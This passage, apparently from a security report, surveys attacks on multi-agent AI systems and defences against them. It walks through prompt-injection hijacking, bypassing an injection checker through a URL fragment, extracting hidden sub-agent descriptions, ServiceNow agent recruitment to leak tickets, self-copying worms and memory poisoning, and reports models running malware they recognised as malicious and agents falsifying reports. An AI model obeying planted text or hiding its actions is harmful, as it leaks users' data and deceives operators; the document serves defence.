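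Two details resemble those in Triedman and colleagues' logs. Five models recognised the typed request as malicious but carried it out anyway. Whenever the malware arrived through a document or another agent, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, with no sign that anything else had happened.

### Demonstrations on commercial toolkits

The security firm Trail of Bits reproduced the hijacking attack using Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. In the basic demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page causes the web agent to pass code to the code-running agent. Because the web agent can delegate to the code-running agent directly, checking the planner's decisions would not catch this handoff.

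Other demonstrations in the set spread the attack over time. In one, the user visits a page that contains a false "user preference", and the web agent saves it to memory. The preference is to send any code found on a website straight to the code agent without asking. Nothing harmful happens until the user asks about a second page, which only has to contain some code. Anyone investigating only the second request would struggle to explain why the system ran the code.

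Trail of Bits also had the web agent use a language model to check web content for attacks, then got around this defence. The attacker put the instruction in a web address, after the # sign, and the user pasted the address into the chat. The check missed the instruction because it covered only content from the web. These demonstrations show that the routes exist, but without success rates they don't show how often the routes would work.

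*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of whether a planner will pass a user's hostile message to a sub-agent. The target was Amazon's sample energy-management application, which is built on the Bedrock Agents service and has a planner and three sub-agents. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat window, and the test involved no planted content.

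The researchers began the attack by working out whether every request went through the planner or whether a router sent simple ones straight to a sub-agent. They then asked about capabilities in general terms, which got the planner to describe its sub-agents despite instructions not to reveal them. Next they wrote a request that the planner would forward to the sub-agent for solar panels, and told the planner to pass it on unchanged. Finally, the sub-agent used its ticket tool to file a fraudulent request for a refund and free credits.

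In the company assistant, a sub-agent's paraphrase helped the attacker by hiding what the text was. Here, where rewording was banned, a paraphrase might have spoiled the attack by changing the exact input that the tool received. A team therefore cannot rely on either rewording text or forwarding it unchanged to prevent an attack.

Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock. The team had switched off the service's optional protections, and Amazon's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack once they turned it on. They tested the filter only against these attacks, which they had not designed to evade it.

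### How newer models fare

The attack success rates in these experiments are no guide to how often a system built today would fail, because the models are old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and the models that leaked the private table or installed malware for another agent are mostly from the first half of 2025. Tests from 2026 suggest that the underlying weakness remains, although some familiar attacks now succeed much less often.

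*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted instructions succeeded on a set of multi-agent tasks. The success rate was 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5, but the researchers warn that attacks adapted to the newer models might still succeed.

Other planted instructions still work well. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests on agents doing what appears to be legal work, without a planner. Attacks succeeded about 58 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, 56 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro and 10 to 13 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of a confidential email. Like the false error message, it altered a detail of the agent's existing task instead of proposing a different task.

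Hijacking exploits the planner's trust in its sub-agents, which neither of those tests isolates. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined that trust directly in eight planner models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, each with four sub-agents. One sub-agent had a harmful or careless goal, such as following instructions from a poisoned web page, and the other three served the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the planner still acted on the risky response 72 per cent of the time on average.

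That number should be read with care, because acting on a risky response did not always end in harm. In tests with the coding program OpenCode, Kimi-K3 followed the contradicted sub-agent in 92 per cent of such cases, against 49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, yet it had the lowest score for final harm of the eight planners. The study does establish that contrary evidence often reached the planner without changing its decision. Even when the planner had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 per cent.

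*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern parallel to the false error. Its system has a planner and nine sub-agents for services such as payments and messages. The attacker controls one sub-agent and has one chance, during one of that sub-agent's own tasks, to persuade the planner to involve it in later tasks outside its role. For instance, a payment agent might try to influence which agent sends the user's messages and to see their contents.

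The attacker was the small model Qwen3.8-Flash, and it used only the malicious sub-agent's own messages. The attack succeeded in 73 per cent of later tasks when GPT-5.6-Sol was the planner, 63 per cent with GLM-5.3, 58 per cent with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 56 per cent with Kimi-K3, 39 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash and 32 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In nearly all the successful cases, the planner put the malicious sub-agent in charge of coordinating the task. The system still completed 87 to 93 per cent of users' tasks, so few users would have had reason to complain.

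This study simulates an attacker-controlled sub-agent and counts unauthorised involvement as success, which is less serious than running malicious code. But like Triedman and colleagues' false errors, the attack uses false reports about the state of the work. Unsupported claims of a new role often failed. When Gemini 3.6 Flash filled every role in the system, it accepted such claims in 16 per cent of tasks, compared with 99 per cent when forged records of earlier tasks supported them.

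The effect could also outlast the attack. In one long run with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacker made nine attempts and stopped at task 63. The false claims stayed in the planner's memory, and the malicious sub-agent's involvement kept rising, peaking at about 67 per cent near task 80.

Zhang and colleagues told the planner not to accept claims of authority from other agents. When the malicious sub-agent merely claimed authority, this instruction cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.6-Sol from 83 to 26 per cent. It had little effect when the sub-agent pretended that its task was still unfinished and that the user's next requests were part of it. Having the planner reason for longer was no more dependable, since Qwen3.8-Flash became easier to fool with that same pretence the more it reasoned.

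## What an attacker gains from each compromised component

In most of the attacks so far, every agent worked as its developer intended and only the content was malicious. An attacker who gains lasting influence over a component can do more, and how much more depends on the component. For each component, a reviewer needs to know what it can read, falsify and trigger, what limits the damage, and what the operator would notice.

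### A sub-agent that reads outside content

Attackers can most easily reach an agent that deals with the outside world. In some designs, including the one Lupinacci and colleagues assume, only one agent does this, and the others work only from what it passes on.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents through 14 routes, using 50 attack texts for each. Instructions planted in documents made the retrieval agent act outside its role in 48 per cent of attempts, the highest rate of any route. Instructions in the responses of outside data services made the code-running agent do so in 44 per cent. The researchers tried three models from 2024 and reported only the highest rate for each route, so the figures are better for comparing routes than for estimating how often a current system would fail.

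In the company assistant, this component is the database agent. It can falsify any figure or error message, but the only direct harm it can do is write to the public table. The user's database permissions limit what it can read.

A deceived database agent tends to leave traces, such as a query on the private table that the question did not require, but one controlled by an attacker can leave fewer. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for attacks on multi-agent systems, includes a compromised agent that produces contradictory or nonsensical output, and describes this behaviour as easier to detect than persuasion. A single plausible but false staff count would be harder still to detect, because it would not look like an attack.

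### A sub-agent that acts

The notification agent receives the planner's instructions, but not the manager's request or the tables. An attacker who controls it can read every message it handles, send any text to any address, and falsify the confirmation. For example, the compromised agent could send the manager's email correctly, send a copy to the attacker, and report only one email sent. The planner would accept the report, but the mail server's log would show two messages. Operators should therefore compare that log with the planner's record.

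This agent cannot fetch data itself. To obtain the social security numbers, it must either wait for the planner to pass them on or persuade the planner to involve it in more tasks, as the malicious sub-agent did in the Show-Up Attack.

That limit disappears if the agent has tools it doesn't need. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running personal agents, gives sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, switched on command-line access and created a sub-agent for a task unrelated to running commands. The sub-agent then followed instructions to make a disguised file executable, run it, and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw did not block any of these steps or ask for confirmation.

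### A reviewing sub-agent

Some systems have a sub-agent that checks work before it takes effect. The company assistant has none, but a team might add one to approve outgoing emails. This reviewer would be a risk even though it would need no dangerous tools, because other components act on its approval. Paul and Nandy describe a compliance agent that reads a planted instruction in a tool's response and approves a request it should have refused. The planner then passes the approval on without checking it. A compromised reviewer can also read every draft it receives and block legitimate work by refusing it.

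An honest reviewer can fail too. In another demonstration by Cai and colleagues, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a compromised sub-agent overwrote it. The file remained marked as safe. An approval is therefore useful only if it applies to the exact version the system later uses.

Whether a risk spreads also depends on when the planner corrects itself. Mao and colleagues looked at tasks in which all four sub-agents had responded and at least one piece of evidence contradicted another. The risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when the planner corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 per cent of cases.

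When many agents share a reviewer, one hostile document can occupy it for so long that other agents have to wait, as *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows. If the system lets work through when the reviewer times out, an attacker could also use the delay to bypass the check.

Operators may notice a sudden change in the approval rate, but they can check more reliably by occasionally submitting a harmless draft that the reviewer should reject.

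### The planner

Compromising the planner does the most damage because sub-agents treat it as their user and have no higher authority to consult when an instruction seems odd. The planner is also the only agent that sees the whole task, so no other agent can tell that an instruction doesn't serve the user's request.

Suppose an attacker controls the planner in the company assistant while a manager is logged in. The planner requests a list of staff with their social security numbers from the database agent, supposedly for a payroll check. It then instructs the notification agent to email the list to an outside accountant. The request to the database agent does not mention the email, and the instruction to the notification agent does not include where the list came from. The planner also writes the reply, so the manager sees a correct answer to the original question.

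Paul and Nandy measured three attacks on the planner's work. Planted instructions made the planner send tasks to the wrong agent in 32 per cent of attempts, corrupted its merging of results in 28 per cent, and stopped it from ending a compromised task in 24 per cent. These attacks succeeded less often than those on agents that read outside content, but the researchers consider them the most damaging when they succeed, because one compromised agent then affects the whole system. The researchers based that judgement on the design and did not measure the damage.

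*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the planner with a sub-agent more directly. The researchers inserted hostile instructions at different points while the system worked on banking, travel and office tasks. The planner ran on GPT-5 mini and the sub-agent on GPT-5 nano. The system carried out the harmful action in 82.0 per cent of runs when the instructions were in the planner's starting input, 76.1 per cent when they were in the sub-agent's report, and 60.6 per cent when they were in the planner's message to the sub-agent. The researchers suggest that a corrupted planner produces a bad plan, which affects every later step.

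The two roles used different models, however, which may account for part of the gap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the rates at the three points were closer, between 78 and 89 per cent. Rewriting either agent's permanent instructions led to harmful actions equally often, in about 85 per cent of runs, but private data leaked more often when the planner was the target (77 per cent, against 63 for the sub-agent). What the planner can reach is therefore a stronger reason to protect it first than how easily attackers can fool it. The 76.1 per cent figure also shows that protecting the planner's instructions is not enough if it still trusts corrupted reports.

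The damage is limited in the company assistant because the planner has no tools apart from its sub-agents, and the database applies the user's permissions regardless of the planner's instructions. But the same planner serves everyone, so an attacker with lasting control can wait for a manager to log in. The operator's best evidence is in the sub-agents' own logs, which may show a query or an email that the user's request doesn't explain.

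### The router and the agent directory

The company assistant's planner relies on its sub-agents' descriptions, but larger systems may have a separate router or a directory in which agents list their abilities. An attacker who controls the router can read the requests it handles and choose which agents receive them. An attacker who can only edit the directory cannot read those requests, but may be able to get work sent to an agent of their choice.

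Mao and colleagues also measured how much effect a false label can have. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a clean-up tool that deletes too much. The planner had four sub-agents, including the risky one, and could change files only by authorising one of them.

In some tasks, the planner saw a label for each sub-agent giving the model's name, its tier (top-of-the-range or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the planner's own model family. Some of these labels were false. In other tasks, the researchers hid the labels. They ran the planners in up to three agent programs, for a total of 16 planner-program combinations and 27,826 valid runs. The results below are for the eight planners run in OpenCode, one of those programs.

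| What happened | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The planner obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky sub-agent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response decided what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The false label had its largest effect on whether the planner obtained the risky response, and the difference had shrunk to about seven percentage points by the time the system acted. Other labels also affected delegation. When the models' names were swapped, the risky sub-agent received work in 79.1 per cent of tasks, up from 64.2 per cent. When the tiers were reversed, the planner called it first in 33.9 per cent of tasks, up from 12.3 per cent.

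The labels may not account for all of these differences, because the set of models behind them also changed in the paper's worked examples.

The researchers also tried three defences, using Minimax-M3 as the planner. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 results across the three programs, although the score for final harm rose slightly in two programs. Certifying that the labels were genuine raised the final harm score in all three, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. A certificate can prove which model is answering, but a genuine model may still have read a poisoned page, and the planner may trust it more because of the certificate.

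Requiring a check before any action improved six of eight measures in OpenCode and in a program called Pi, but only two in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's planners saw a safer response in 20.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.6 per cent in OpenCode, so they often had little to check against. The check also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

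An accurate directory of agents can still help an attacker. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist product lets AI agents find one another and share tasks. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, showed how a harmless agent could use this feature to recruit a more powerful one.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised support tickets. The other could read, create and update records. The attacker was an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. The attack worked as follows:

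1. The attacker opened a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket.
3. The instructions told the agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's, and to find another agent if it could not do this itself.
4. The system found the record-keeping agent, which made the copy.
5. The attacker opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

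The attack succeeded because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used similar instructions to give a user administrator rights and send data out by email.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and newly published agents were discoverable. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. In November, The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

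AppOmni recommends grouping agents into small, single-purpose teams and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. It also suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. In this case, a request to categorise a ticket led the agents to change a record, which is a clear warning sign. AppOmni sells a product that does this kind of monitoring, and its report gives no success rates, but anyone with adequate logs can make the comparison.

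The company assistant has no such discovery feature, but its planner plays a similar part in the email leak.

### Agents that create other agents

Some agents can create new sub-agents during a task, and a new agent may start with much more than its instructions. Cai and colleagues studied what such "children" take over from a compromised parent, mainly in OpenClaw. They found four problems:

- A child can receive a copy of its parent's entire context, including any planted instructions.
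- It can receive tools that its task does not require.
- It keeps the old copy after the parent's context changes, so removing a planted instruction from the parent does not remove it from the child.
- It can shut down another child of the same parent, which might be the one doing the safety checks.

To show that a child agent inherits its parent's context, the researchers told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user mentioned a particular word. They then had it create a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the child, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule. If every agent passes on its full context in this way, one instruction planted in the planner can reach every descendant.

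In the shutdown example, one child agent reported the price of Bitcoin and another tracked it. The reporting agent shut down the tracking agent when told to, without asking the parent. An owner would probably notice a missing agent, but inherited instructions and outdated copies are harder to detect because each child appears to be working normally.

All five other models that the researchers tried had the same weaknesses, so changing the model is unlikely to help. Two other programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better on some points. Both start their child agents from a short prompt written for the role, and neither supports the kind of long-lived child that shut down its sibling. Cai and colleagues think this is mostly because the programs have fewer features, and warn that later additions could bring the problems back. The demonstrations show what can happen but do not measure how often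 it would happen.

The researchers propose giving each child agent only the context its role requires and fixing its permissions when the parent creates it. They also propose a shared record of withdrawn information, which a child would check before acting.

### Spread from one agent to the next

Planted text can also copy itself between existing agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built a text that makes an agent abandon its task, do something useful to the attacker, and repeat the text in its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. Agents add data to a note inside the text as it spreads. In one scenario, a document reader reads the text, a database agent adds private records to the note, and a coding agent writes the program that sends them out.

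The researchers tested chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent could see only part of the earlier conversation than when every agent could see all of it, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain. With only partial access, a version that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents. When agents shared the full conversation, however, this simpler version was better at stealing data in longer chains, probably because the agents had less to do.

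These models are now old, but self-copying attacks still worked in 2026. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on OpenClaw agents that talk to one another in shared chat channels. An attack counted as successful only if the targeted agent saved the hostile instructions in its own configuration file, ran the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the instructions on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63 per cent of attacks succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5.

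The infection was also persistent. In all 90 further trials, the instructions were still in the configuration file after five restarts. Some agents refused to run the attacker's command but spread the instructions anyway, so an operator who looked only for harmful commands would miss them. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found it switched on in few if any of the public configurations they examined.

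OpenClaw's agents were equals in a chat, but the company assistant's sub-agents can reach each other only through the planner. A self-copying text would therefore have to survive the planner's rewording. In the AgentWorm tests, infections that agents had to write out for each other travelled an average of 3.0 steps out of a possible five, because the wording became vaguer each time. Those spread by a web link or an add-on package stayed intact and averaged 4.1 and 4.8 steps respectively. Rewording can slow this kind of attack, but it would not have prevented the email leak, where only one instruction had to get through.

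### Shared memory

An attacker who can write to a memory store can influence every agent that reads it. The store takes no action itself, but each of those agents acts with its own tools and its current user's permissions. An attacker who can read the store may learn what agents saved while working for other people. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines attacks that spread through stored files and points out that even reading can threaten integrity when the reader is a language model, since a file that an agent opens can change what the agent does next.

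An attacker can make a planted memory more likely to be retrieved by manipulating the model that scores it. This weakens the protection that many memory systems should get from retrieving only a few entries at a time. Lee and Tiwari tested this in a simulated town where each agent recalled the three memories with the best scores for recency, relevance and importance, and a language model rated the importance. When the planted text included a message to the rating model, GPT-4o raised the text's importance score from 1.9 to the maximum of 10. The infection then reached every agent in a ten-agent town in about five turns. Without the message, it died out after about three.

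What an attacker gains from compromising the memory depends on who can write to it, how long entries last, and whether an entry can influence its own ranking. The clearest warning sign is the same odd behaviour appearing in unrelated sessions, particularly if it returns after a restart.

### Blocking the whole system

An attacker may want only to stop the service. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction that makes an agent repeat it endlessly and pass it to every agent it can contact. Each agent becomes too busy to work and blocks its neighbours in turn. The instruction contains nothing obviously harmful, so a model's safety training may not stop the model from following it.

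In groups of ten agents built with the AutoGen framework, the attack blocked 79 per cent of agents using GPT-4o mini, but only 30 per cent of those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the connection patterns tested, the most vulnerable was the star, in which one central agent connects to all the others. The attack blocked 92 to 98 per cent of agents in the star, depending on the model, and peaked in about four turns. In randomly connected groups, it blocked 67 to 75 per cent.

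The result is relevant here because a planner and its sub-agents form a star network. But the models are from 2023 to early 2025 and the agents could talk freely, so the figures may not apply to a planner that gives each sub-agent one task at a time. Yang and colleagues found little other direct evidence about attacks on shared resources and control components.

Operators would notice this attack quickly, because costs rise while answers stop. Limiting the number of rounds caps the cost of each request, but the request may still fail if blocking is as fast as in these tests.

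### The company assistant, component by component

The next table applies the analysis to the company assistant, including components that its developers might add later.

| Component | What it could do if compromised | What the operator might see | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Report false figures, copy private data into the public table, or ask the planner to send it out | Queries that the question did not require, or unexpected rows in the public table | The user's database permissions, and the lack of an email tool |
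| Notification agent | Send extra or altered emails and report success | A mail log that does not match the planner's record | No access to the tables |
| Planner | Misuse both sub-agents and hide it from the user | Queries or emails that the user's request does not explain | No direct access to the tables or mail server, and the user's database permissions |
| Sub-agent descriptions | Send work and data to the wrong agent | An edited description, or an agent doing unfamiliar work | Control over who can edit them, and the small number of agents |
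| Reviewing agent, if added | Approve harmful emails or block legitimate ones | A change in the approval rate, or approval of a test draft it should reject | No tools of its own, and human approval for sensitive emails |
| Shared memory, if added | Bring false facts or hostile instructions into later tasks | The same odd behaviour in unrelated sessions | Control over who can write to it, and expiry dates for entries |
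| Agents created during a task, if added | Keep following instructions that the planner no longer has | Actions unrelated to the new agent's task | A short brief instead of the planner's full context, and only the tools the task requires |
| Any agent under a blocking attack | Repeat itself and stop the others from working | Rising costs and no answers | Limits on rounds, time and spending |

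## Dividing tools and data among the agents

An attacker who takes over an agent gains access to all the tools and data that agent can use. The designer can therefore limit the damage mainly by choosing how many agents to have and which tools and data each can use.

### What a split can gain

A sub-agent with one job needs few tools and can run in its own sandbox, and developers can restrict the reading of untrusted text to agents that cannot take actions. Having several agents does not by itself provide these protections. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) treats a split as justified when, for example, agents need materially different permissions or one has to check another's work, but not just because a developer can name several roles.

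In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) measured how much restricting an agent's tools reduces successful attacks. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else, and its security properties are backed by mathematical proofs. The agent performed simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Without seL4, attacks succeeded in 52 per cent of runs. Sandboxing the agent with seL4 but leaving it every tool reduced this only to 48 per cent, while having the kernel allow only the tools each task required reduced it to 7 per cent.

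Every attack that still worked used a tool the task needed. About half used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. Without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58 per cent of its tasks, compared with 68 per cent when it had every tool, although that difference may be due to chance. The tool lists came from the benchmark's solutions, and a developer who must grant tools before knowing the task would probably grant more. The agent also ran on an old model, GPT-4o mini.

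This was a single agent with a different tool list for each task, so the benefit doesn't require a planner. A planner becomes useful when one request needs several sets of tools that should be kept separate.

Separate sandboxes matter most for agents that run code. According to Alhindi, agent frameworks typically run all agents and tools in one process, so a hijacked agent has the authority of the whole system. In the seL4 design, each agent has its own compartment and its own budget of processor time. An agent that floods a tool with calls uses up only its own budget, and a supervisor can stop it while the others keep working.

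*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a sandbox for generated code allow only the connections the code needs, and warns that data can still leave in the code's output. Sandboxing would not have stopped the email leak in the company assistant, because the data travelled in permitted messages.

### What a handover can lose

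Every split adds a handover, so the agent that decides may not have read the evidence itself. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this effect on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. They asked 180 questions about fictional events, with the answers in a folder that held forged records alongside the genuine ones. Each forgery could be recognised because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that genuine records carry.

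| Wrong answers out of 180 | Planner reads the files | Cheaper sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5, with Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper model) | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6-sol, with GPT-5.6-terra as the cheaper model) | 0 | 44 | 1 |

(The Claude Code row is for a set of five forged documents, and the Codex row for a single note supposedly by a senior archivist.)

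When the planner, Opus 5, opened the forged files itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. When it delegated the reading to Haiku 4.5, the summaries mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs, and the planner still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those. The planner also took about half as many steps when it delegated. Wang and Mannby hypothesise that nothing prompts the planner to check when it receives a ready-made summary.

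Their conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent goes a little too far. Haiku 4.5 working alone was wrong 136 times on the same forgeries, so the planner did catch some errors. Another style of forgery fooled Codex's planner in 172 of 180 runs even without delegation. Delegation does harm when the reading agent misses something the planner would have noticed. This is another reason to give the reading agent a strong model, and also a reason to let the planner open the original.

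### One agent, a planner or a group of equals

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with centralised systems, which have a planner, and decentralised systems, in which agents pass work among themselves. All used GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each design completed in full.

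| Design | Harmful code (RedCode) | Instructions added to a normal request (ASB) | Harmful web tasks (SafeArena) | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Planner, Magentic-One | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| Planner, LangGraph | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| Planner, OpenAI Agents | 69.8 | 70.7 | – | 20.5 |
| Decentralised, Swarm | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
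| Decentralised, LangGraph | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

(The outcomes published for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong.)

No design does best throughout, and the three planner systems differ from one another about as much as they differ from the single agent. Yang and colleagues note that a change of architecture often alters several things at once, such as which agents can communicate, what they share and which of them hold authority. The harmful instructions also came mostly through the user's prompt, so the results are better evidence of how well the systems refuse bad requests than of how well they resist planted text.

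Magentic-One's planner gave its web agent isolated commands, such as clicking a button, and in 66 per cent of SafeArena runs no agent objected to the harmful task. Following the advice to give each sub-agent only the context it needs limits how far hostile text can spread, but it also leaves the sub-agent unable to recognise a harmful purpose. When these aims conflict, limiting context is probably the better choice, because software can enforce limits on context and tools but cannot make a sub-agent reliably refuse harmful tasks.

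The largest comparison of agent designs for ordinary mistakes, with no attacker, is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, design and task set, with the same total text budget for each design. In the "independent" design, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers. In the "hybrid" design, a planner directs sub-agents that can also communicate directly with each other.

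| Design | Tasks completed | Extra turns | Error growth in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Planner | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The multi-agent designs failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The researchers say errors grew less with the planner because it checked sub-agents' work before combining it.

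The averages also combine very different results across tasks. A planner raised the success rate by 81 per cent on financial analysis, which can be split into parallel research, and halved it on a crafting game in which each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones pass that mark on more tasks, so permissions are probably now a stronger reason to split a system than performance.

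Splitting tools among agents by permission need not make legitimate tasks much harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided an existing benchmark's tools among two to four sub-agents under a planner and found no substantial increase in the difficulty of these tasks.

### Applying the Rule of Two to the whole team

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for deciding which permissions to keep apart. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

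- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. A new session means an empty context, because text the agent has already read can still influence it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to giving each agent the least access it needs, and does not claim the rule prevents lesser harms such as a false answer.

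Applying the rule to each agent separately can miss an attack, as the company assistant shows. In a manager's session, the database agent reads outside text (A) and private data (B), and its query tool can also write to the public table (C). This agent breaks the rule on its own, which is why the copying attack works. If the developers make the query tool read-only, the database agent has only A and B, the notification agent has only C, and the planner has none of the three directly. Every agent then follows the rule, but the email leak still works because the planner passes both the planted instruction and the social security numbers to the notification agent, which can send them.

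*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if it requires a combination of abilities. For example, if one agent can read sensitive data and another can send messages outside the system, together they may be able to leak the data. Approving each agent individually therefore does not guarantee that the team is safe.

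Alhindi turned the rule into a check on the whole team:

1. Label each tool U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes or sends something.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second, by message or through a shared store.
3. Follow the arrows from every agent with a U tool. The agents they reach, including the starting ones, form the set R(U). Do the same from the P tools to get R(P).
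4. The team breaks the rule if any agent in both R(U) and R(P) has a C tool.

The team in the company assistant with a read-only query tool fails because both sets contain all three agents and the notification agent has a C tool.

Alhindi tried the check on a five-agent team that pays suppliers' invoices. Each agent followed the rule on its own, but four of the five broke it as part of the team. A shared ledger was one route by which email text could reach two of those four. In the live test, a message from a supplier's usual address contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the planner in 23 of 40 runs, and the planner changed the account in seven. No money went to the new account during the test, but the next payment would have.

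The repair replaced the agent that read email with a parser, an ordinary program with no language model. The parser passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This works only when a team needs a few fixed fields, and the parser has to check their format, since a free-text field would let such a note reach the agents again. The test covered only one team, one email and one old model.

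The check reports every possible path, however unlikely, so most planner systems that handle both outside text and private data will fail it. It is more useful for finding which link to cut than for deciding whether a system is ready.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for cutting such links. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The company assistant can use four of the patterns as follows.

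| Pattern | In the company assistant | What planted text can still do | What the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The planner picks from ready-made queries and emails, and never sees the results | Mislead the person who reads the results | Requests not on the list, and steps that depend on a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The planner fixes the sequence of calls before any agent reads a table | Change the content of a planned email | Choosing the next step from what the data show |
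| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each customer complaint and returns only yes or no | Change the answer for its own complaint | Comparing complaints, or summarising them freely |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording once it has a query | As much as before, since the pattern guards against hostile users | Replies that depend on the original wording |

The other two, the dual LLM and code-then-execute, keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context altogether.

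Plan-then-execute suits a planner best, but ordinary code has to enforce the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents kept to the structure of their declared plan in only 22 to 45 per cent of runs. Software that enforced the declared structure raised success on a set of simulated household tasks from 48 to 92 per cent, so enforcement need not make an agent less capable.

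A fixed plan doesn't stop planted text from altering the details of a planned step, such as the recipient of an email if the address comes from the data. The plan also governs only the planner's calls, so the database agent still chooses its own queries within its step and can copy private data if it has write access.

The pattern also doesn't protect against a plan that is harmful from the start. Arora and colleagues found that systems with a separate planning stage tended to carry out such plans without reconsidering them, so any check on the plan has to come before the first step.

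The pattern reduces an assistant's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. A database assistant loses more if no model may read the results, because the assistant can then no longer judge whether they answer the question. The pattern is least suited to open-ended web browsing. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers have so far applied these methods only where the agent knows in advance all its tools and what each will do.

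### The company assistant redesigned

The company assistant could keep its three agents and change what they may touch. The following design is an application of these ideas, not a tested system:

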